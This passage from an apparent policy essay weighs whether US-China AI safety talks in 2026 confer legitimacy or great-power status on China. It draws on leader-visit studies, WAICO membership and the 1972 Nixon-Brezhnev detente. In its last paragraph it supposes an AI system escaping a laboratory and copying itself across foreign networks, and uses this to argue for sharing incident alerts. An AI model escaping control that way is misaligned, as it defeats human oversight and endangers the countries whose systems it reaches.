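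Host leaders saw no detectable gain in approval among their own citizens, even when an unpopular host received a popular guest. Malis and Smith can still be right that visits help hosts stay in office, because a ruler's opponents can decide he is secure without approving of him.

If these results apply to US-China visits, Xi's trip to Washington in September 2026 would have slightly and briefly improved American opinion of China's leadership, while Trump's trip to Beijing in May would have improved Chinese opinion of American leadership. Xi could expect a smaller gain than average because he has led China since 2012. People who worry about foreign approval of the Chinese government therefore have more reason to object when Chinese leaders visit the United States than when American leaders visit China.

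The researchers looked at opinion only in the host country. They didn't ask whether people in the visitor's own country came to think better of the host, an effect that critics of trips to Beijing often have in mind. The study therefore doesn't show whether Americans warmed to Xi when they saw their president in Beijing.

Most AI safety contact probably has no such effect on the public. The researchers found no media coverage of public events, such as tours or televised press conferences, for 17 of the 86 visits, and those visits had no detectable effect on approval. Few Americans are likely to hear about a meeting of computer scientists. Large summits may also have a smaller effect for each guest, since the average effect was bigger when the researchers excluded trips that included a multilateral meeting. Reporters have dozens of delegations to cover at an event like the one at Bletchley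 Park, where British politicians argued over China's invitation.

### Whether other governments follow Washington

Governments can learn what China is like from their own embassies and intelligence services, so they don't need to infer it from an American visit. They might still watch what Washington does to learn what they can do without annoying it. If the United States holds AI talks with China, a smaller country may conclude that it can safely do the same.

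China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) offers a rough test of this. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries around its AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These were almost certainly WAICO's other founders, since Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts 29 signatories including China. Eight more had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

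Some members, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, had little American goodwill to lose, but Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Senegal are democracies that deal with both the United States and China. None of the 37 countries on SESEC's list belongs to NATO, and Japan, South Korea and Australia are also missing. America's closest allies may have been following its lead or had their own reasons to be wary of China. India, Mexico and Nigeria also stayed out, so China has not won over the whole developing world.

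It is hard to tell whether American contact with China encouraged any country to join the organization. China first proposed it in July 2025, when the Trump administration had no official AI dialogue with Beijing. But by the time countries signed, Trump had discussed AI with Xi in Beijing, and China had announced that talks would follow. Some governments may have taken this as permission to join.

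WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, and China's foreign ministry gave the same number of founding members in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). If Washington's permission mattered much, more countries should have joined after the September summit. The matching counts are weak evidence that the summit made no difference, since a count of founding members might leave out countries that joined later.

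The Shanghai partnerships may in turn have made Washington keener to continue talking about AI. Asia Times reported that the Chinese state media and commentators who attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear cited the partnerships as one cause of that fear. The partnerships can't have started the conversation, because the two leaders had already discussed AI in May.

American officials evidently don't expect their partners to follow them automatically. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that Washington planned to make its partners choose sides. The State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".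 The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and officials had not yet sent it.

Kazakhstan had already joined groups on both sides. It belongs to WAICO and to the American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). Kenya similarly belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined.

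Official talks between Washington and Beijing make the American warning harder to defend. If American diplomats pressed a Kazakh minister to leave WAICO, he could reply that Trump had just agreed to a regular AI dialogue with Xi. The diplomats could reasonably answer that discussing accidents with a rival is different from joining its organization. But the minister would still have a better excuse for staying than he had before the summit, even if the talks had not changed his opinion of China.

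Close US allies don't always wait for Washington. Britain began its own AI dialogue with China in 2025, while the Trump administration still had none.

### Acceptance without Western contact

China can offer most of these countries more than a good reputation in Washington. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's attempt to lead on AI governance would gain little support without its models. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked among the top three models on one index. Anyone can download and modify it, and it costs much less to run than the leading American models. China has also promised about 5,000 training places through groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

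Estimates of how widely people use Chinese models vary a lot. Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads in total for Alibaba's Qwen family, while The Next Web gives three billion in six months. One developer can download the same model many times. Downloads are also better evidence of price and quality than of whether users approve of how China governs AI.

Joining WAICO is similarly ambiguous. The organization says any state can join, and it offers training and technology, so a government with no opinion of Chinese AI policy could still have a reason to join. Membership would be clearer evidence of support if Washington began to punish countries for it, because governments that stayed would be doing so despite the penalties.

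Even so, China won these partners without Western governments vouching for it first. If Western scientists had boycotted every Chinese AI safety meeting in 2026, Indonesia would still have had a use for cheap models and free training. A Western refusal to talk would therefore take away little of what such governments need from China's AI program. It could matter more to people in the West, since Brazil's membership of WAICO is unlikely to make many Americans trust Chinese AI.

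Western safety tests may still be useful to countries outside the West. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, so many of them probably can't check the safety of an advanced model themselves. Test results from a respected American or British institute could reassure them about a model or put them off it. But those institutes can already test downloadable Chinese models without dialogue with Beijing.

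China's own export policy may affect its reputation abroad more than Western contact does. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download the companies' models. If China stopped those downloads, it would probably lose more goodwill in countries like Indonesia and Kenya than if the United States canceled AI talks with it.

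## Whether a peer great power gains status

A critic could accept that AI talks do little for the Communist Party's legitimacy and still object that they make China look like America's equal. A developer in Nairobi who uses a Chinese model may not care how China ranks among the great powers, but Chinese leaders do, and American opinion on this matters most.

### Why status depends on other states

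A state can build missiles and train engineers on its own, but it has status only if other states acknowledge it. In *Quest for Status* (2019), Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko use ideas from social psychology to explain how China and Russia have sought that acknowledgment. They describe three strategies:

- Social mobility means copying the practices of higher-ranking states in the hope of joining their clubs.
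- Social competition means trying to beat the leading states at what they do best, such as building weapons.
- Social creativity means claiming to excel at something else, or arguing that a trait others look down on is really a strength.

China could pursue all three through AI. It could set up a safety institute in the hope of joining the Western network, train a better model than any American company has, or present itself as the country that brings AI to the developing world. A better model would impress people whatever the US government thought of it, but a safety institute would do much less for China's status if the network's members ignored it.

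Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) examines what happens when a state gets less acknowledgment than its leaders think it deserves. He estimated status from the diplomatic missions that states send one another, and found that states with a larger shortfall were more likely to start conflicts. If this applies to China, denying it status could make conflict more likely, and critics of engagement should take that into account. But embassies are a crude measure here, because the United States has had one in Beijing since 1979 and an AI dialogue would not change the count.

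Marina Duque also studied embassies, in *Recognizing International Status* (2018). She argued that researchers had focused too much on what states possess and too little on their relations with one another. She also argued that a state tends to gain recognition more easily when others already treat it as important.

Recognition from the highest-status states should confer the most status, particularly when few states receive it. Suppose each state has a status score and divides it equally among the states it treats as peers, which is roughly how Google first ranked web pages. If the United States has 60 points and treats six states as peers, each gets 10. If it treats only China as a peer, China gets all 60. A state with 6 points can give China at most 6.

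### Two opposite predictions

One argument is that an AI dialogue would not raise China's status because everyone already regards it as a great power. China has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, nuclear weapons and the world's second-largest economy, and American presidents have been visiting for more than 50 years. Kim Jong Un, by contrast, could gain a great deal of standing from one meeting with Trump because he had so little before it.

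The opposing argument is that a peer has the most to gain, because only the leading power can grant another state equality with itself. Brazil and Pakistan can call China a superpower, but that does not settle whether it ranks equally with the United States. The United States comes close to settling this question when it meets with China alone to discuss a technology that both consider decisive.

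These arguments are partly about different kinds of status. China is already accepted as a great power and can't gain much more from that acceptance, but it might still gain rank among the great powers. The arguments also predict different behavior. If China has little status left to gain, its leaders should treat AI talks as ordinary business and concede only what the practical benefits justify. If they still value being recognized as an equal, they should be willing to make concessions for a particular format or phrase.

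### What equality was worth to Moscow

The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1972. It already had a permanent Security Council seat and a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's. On May 29, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow. In the first of its twelve articles, the two governments based their relations on "sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage". In the second, they promised to recognize each other's security interests on the principle of equality, and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with their aims.

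Soviet leaders valued this text highly. A year earlier the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told a Party congress that no significant international question could be settled without the Soviet Union or against its wishes, and now an American president had signed something similar. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who worked on the arms control talks of the time, argues in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985) that Moscow took the Basic Principles far more seriously than Washington did. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had kept the State Department out of the drafting, which suggests he didn't expect the document to guide much of the department's work.

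Brezhnev also made a sacrifice to hold the summit. Two weeks before Nixon arrived, American forces mined the harbors of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to cancel, but he received Nixon anyway. He had other reasons, including an arms control treaty and the hope of more trade, so it is impossible to say how much of the sacrifice was for equality. But the ceiling argument alone does not explain why a superpower would care so much about the wording of a declaration.

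The status was worth much less than Moscow had hoped. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that he might act alone if Washington refused. The United States refused and put its forces on alert worldwide. Kissinger then negotiated between Israel, Egypt and Syria himself, leaving the Soviet Union with little part in the diplomacy.

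The Nixon administration agreed to give Soviet goods normal tariff treatment, but Congress made this conditional on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow abandoned the trade agreement in January 1975.

The two governments also disagreed about what equality allowed. When the Soviet Union and Cuba helped one side win in Angola in 1975 and 1976, Soviet leaders thought they were doing what the United States had always done for its friends. Many Americans thought the Soviets were seeking the unilateral advantage that Brezhnev had renounced. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan by the end of the decade, and President Carter responded with a grain embargo and an Olympic boycott.

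The Soviet case therefore supports the equality argument about leaders' motives and the ceiling argument about results. Moscow badly wanted acknowledgment from Washington but gained little influence from it beyond what Soviet weapons already provided. The acknowledgment may even have done harm by encouraging expectations that the United States had no intention of meeting.

### A "new type of great-power relations"

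Xi Jinping proposed a "new type of great-power relations" with the United States while he was still vice president, and explained it to President Obama at a meeting in California in June 2013. Its three parts were no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and cooperation that benefits both countries. Chinese officials usually translate *daguo*, the word for "great power", as "major country" in English, which sounds more modest.

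In November 2013 Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said that the United States wanted to put a new model of major power relations into practice, but American officials later mostly avoided the phrase. They worried that "mutual respect" would commit them to respecting China's claims to Taiwan and disputed islands, and that Japan and other allies would conclude that Washington and Beijing were arranging Asia's affairs between them. China was already recognized as a large and powerful country, and both worries were about what it could do later with the acknowledgment.

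By 2025 President Trump was using grander language than Xi. On social media, he announced their October meeting in South Korea as a gathering of "the G2". According to Fortune (2025), Xi listed AI among several areas for cooperation and wanted the two countries to demonstrate "their responsibility as major powers".

### Geneva and the May 2026 summit

The first official talks on AI came earlier, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls them a mismatch. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, who used the meeting to complain about American export controls. The two governments held no second round under President Biden, but in November 2024 he and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

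Beijing treated the Geneva talks as a chance to ask for something, which suggests that meeting with the Americans was not enough of a reward by itself. If it had valued the talks mainly as a sign of equality, it would have had reason to make them succeed so that more would follow.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi proposed "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", as CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* records. Trump accepted a version of this, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described such a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". This was a gain for Xi, because the Obama administration had backed away from his earlier slogan. But according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, the two leaders meant different things by their reset: Trump wanted China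 to open its market to American business, while Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington did not hold back China's rise.

Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the summit had elaborate ceremony but few major new deals. It called the United States and China "the world's two most powerful countries" in the same paragraph that identified Xi as General Secretary and not as President, so Heritage was evidently willing to acknowledge China's rank without using Xi's presidential title.

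The two leaders also agreed in Beijing to start official AI talks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that these would be the first under Trump, and Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation.

### One dialogue with two names

The September talks took place during trade consultations, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American account, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

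| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The substance is almost identical. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the list China gave its own readers uses "AI" throughout. Neither government can make the other adopt its vocabulary, which is a small sign of equality.

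Beijing attached more importance to the word "respect", which describes the relationship as a whole. In China's version, the two countries base their ties on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House had left out "respect" in its May text, and called its September fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Respect is the term that most directly concerns status, and it appears mainly in the Chinese versions. Even China's list does not include "equality", a word Nixon conceded to Brezhnev.

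The AI dialogue comes seventh of eight items on China's list, after cooperation against illegal drugs and just before the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta, so it does not look like the centerpiece. Chinese officials were still positive about it. The headline of the Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) comes from China's comment on the deal.

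### The missing November round

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent said beforehand that Trump and Xi's November 19 meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. Two days before it, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

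The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no separate round of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on November 24, had a caption that still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

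Bessent announced a more specific result, that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua reported that Xi recommended human control of AI in general, but it did not report an agreement about military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

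A state that wanted the talks mainly for status would have good reason to publicize each round. Beijing's silence about November is therefore mild evidence against the equality argument, though a postponement would also explain it.

### What each side paid

Ceremony is poor evidence of how much a state values status, because a state gives up so little by taking part in it. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged, while their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. A concession would be better evidence, especially if the practical benefits of the talks could not explain it.

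Washington does not seem to have given China more access to chips in exchange for the AI dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said the H200, which AsiaOne describes as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy with a license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. The September agreements included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, but these were reciprocal, and neither government tied them to AI.

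The clearest American concession was verbal. Trump accepted Xi's formula about strategic stability and gave him a state visit. China's list also mentions that the two countries fought side by side as allies in the Second World War, a compliment that treats them as equals.

China's concessions are harder to identify. It had wanted relief from export controls in 2024, and in 2026 it agreed to regular talks without getting any. It also accepted an incident channel, which Bessent had pressed for. China has its own reasons to want a warning if an American model escapes human control, so it may have given up nothing it wanted to keep, though someone who believes that Beijing prizes equality could call these moves concessions. Xi also went ahead with the meeting when the new chip restrictions came out, but he was about to host 20 other economies at the same summit, and refusing to see Trump would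 have spoiled the occasion.

Nuclear arms control offers a clearer test, because China turned down talks that would have formally placed it beside the two nuclear superpowers. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join American and Russian arms control talks, and put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs in Vienna to highlight its absence. Beijing refused because its arsenal was far smaller than theirs and limits would have constrained the arsenal's growth. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese diplomat, said that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. In July 2024 China also suspended its separate nuclear talks with Washington in protest at arms sales to Taiwan.

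Beijing evidently puts some interests ahead of being treated as an equal. It accepts talks between two great powers when they require little of it and refuses them when they would limit its weapons or when it wants to punish Washington. AI talks have required little so far. By Bessent's account, the two leaders have agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, but neither government has accepted limits on the models its laboratories can build. If Washington proposed real limits on Chinese models and Beijing accepted them in return for being treated as an equal, that would be much stronger evidence that Beijing values the status.

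### Slowing down and staying ahead

Many Chinese commentators suspect that the real purpose of American talk about AI risk is to keep China behind. According to Asia Times (2026), they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks, and thought that further curbs would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Washington did tighten its controls two months after the September summit.

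The suspicion has some logic. Suppose Chinese laboratories are eight months behind American ones and both sides agree to work at half speed. The gap in capability stays the same but takes twice as long to close, so a slowdown would protect America's rank. A cap on capability would have the opposite effect, because American laboratories would stop when they reached it and Chinese ones would catch up. A Chinese negotiator who worries about status should therefore ask which kind of limit the Americans have in mind before deciding that it is a trap.

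American officials have given Beijing reason to be wary, but that doesn't show that the safety talks are a tool of containment. Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so he wasn't asking both countries to slow down. Washington is also openly trying to hold China back with export controls, and it doesn't need a dialogue to do that.

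Not all state-linked commentary is suspicious either. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a piece from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says the prospects for cooperation had improved over the preceding months. It calls for the November talks to define a serious risk and to decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Enforceable duties would bind Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, so the writer is unlikely to see the dialogue purely as a trap.

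### Whether the side that asks loses status

Diplomats call the side that asks for a negotiation the *demandeur* and generally consider its position weak. Asking reveals that it needs something, so the other side can demand concessions in return for agreeing. Chinese state media portrayed Washington as the *demandeur* when they claimed it had requested the AI talks out of fear that it was losing its lead.

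It isn't clear who first asked for the talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold them, and Xi had already named AI as an area for cooperation the previous October.

A government that asks for talks loses status only among people who think the other side needed them less. Bessent presents the same dialogue to Americans as something the United States can safely hold because it is in the lead. An American who believes him will not see the talks as a sign of weakness, but a reader of Global Times will. Each government can therefore tell its own public that it entered the talks as the stronger party, and both publics can conclude that their own country gained status.

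Foreign governments are harder to persuade, but they can learn less from a request for talks than one might expect. A government might ask because it is falling behind or because it has seen a danger in its own laboratories that the other side hasn't noticed. The second reason is more likely for the country with the more advanced models, so a request from Washington could easily be a sign that the United States is ahead.

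### Respect and influence

"Status" can mean that people think well of a state, or that they think it is powerful. A study of COVID-19 aid found that Americans gained respect for foreign countries that donated it, but did not come to see those countries as more influential.

AI safety work could have a similar effect. If China warned the United States about a dangerous flaw in a widely used model, Americans might well respect China more. They would have little reason to think China more powerful, because the warning would be evidence of responsible conduct rather than better technology. Attending a meeting is a weaker case because a delegation mostly gives its time, unlike a donor, who gives something away.

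AI talks are more likely to improve China's reputation for responsibility than to raise its influence, though critics usually worry about its influence. A country can have either without the other. Few people dispute Norway's good conduct, but it is not generally considered a great power. The Soviet Union had enormous influence in 1972, even though Americans had little affection for it. China's perceived power in AI comes mainly from things people can observe without any dialogue, such as the quality of its models and the number of companies that use them.

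The AI dialogue could still add to China's perceived influence if American officials describe the participants as the two AI superpowers, because this tells people who can't judge a model for themselves which countries matter. Bessent did this again in his November speech, where he wanted the two nations to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". Officials could explain the talks just as well without such phrases by saying that Chinese models could cause accidents in America.

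### The states outside the room

Talks between two countries can also raise the status of both relative to the countries they leave out. As the scoring example above shows, if the United States and China each treat only the other as a peer, they give all their acknowledgment to each other and none to France or India.

Nixon and Brezhnev anticipated this objection, and in the eleventh article of the Basic Principles they denied any claim to special rights in world affairs and affirmed the sovereign equality of all states. Few other countries were reassured. When the two superpowers signed a further agreement in 1973, on preventing nuclear war, some of America's European allies feared that Washington and Moscow meant to run the world together. China objected most strongly. Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in 1974 that the two superpowers were the biggest oppressors of the age, and that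 China would never become a superpower.

Beijing has been uneasy about joining such a pair ever since. In 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao said it was baseless and wrong to think that China and the United States would manage world affairs by themselves. China presents itself as a leader of the developing world, and its new AI organization would appeal less to Kenya or Indonesia if Beijing and Washington made the important decisions in private. In its comments on the November agenda, Yuyuan Tantian wanted China to take a full part in AI discussions and more countries to have a voice in them.

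Chinese institutions do sometimes describe China and the United States as a special pair. An English summary from Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes the two countries as major AI powers. Fudan University (2026) reports that both leaders consider their countries' relationship the most important in the world. These descriptions are fairly accurate, which limits how much status the talks can add. Officials in Paris and Delhi would know which two countries lead in AI even without the dialogue.

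The incident channel could create a more practical inequality. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and began copying itself across foreign networks, Washington and Beijing might exchange a warning within the hour. Neither has said whether it would pass the warning on, so Canada or Japan might not learn of the danger until the system reached their computers. Having this information first would give the two governments power over other countries, which would then have reason to court them. Washington and Beijing could prevent much of this by agreeing to share serious alerts with every affected country.
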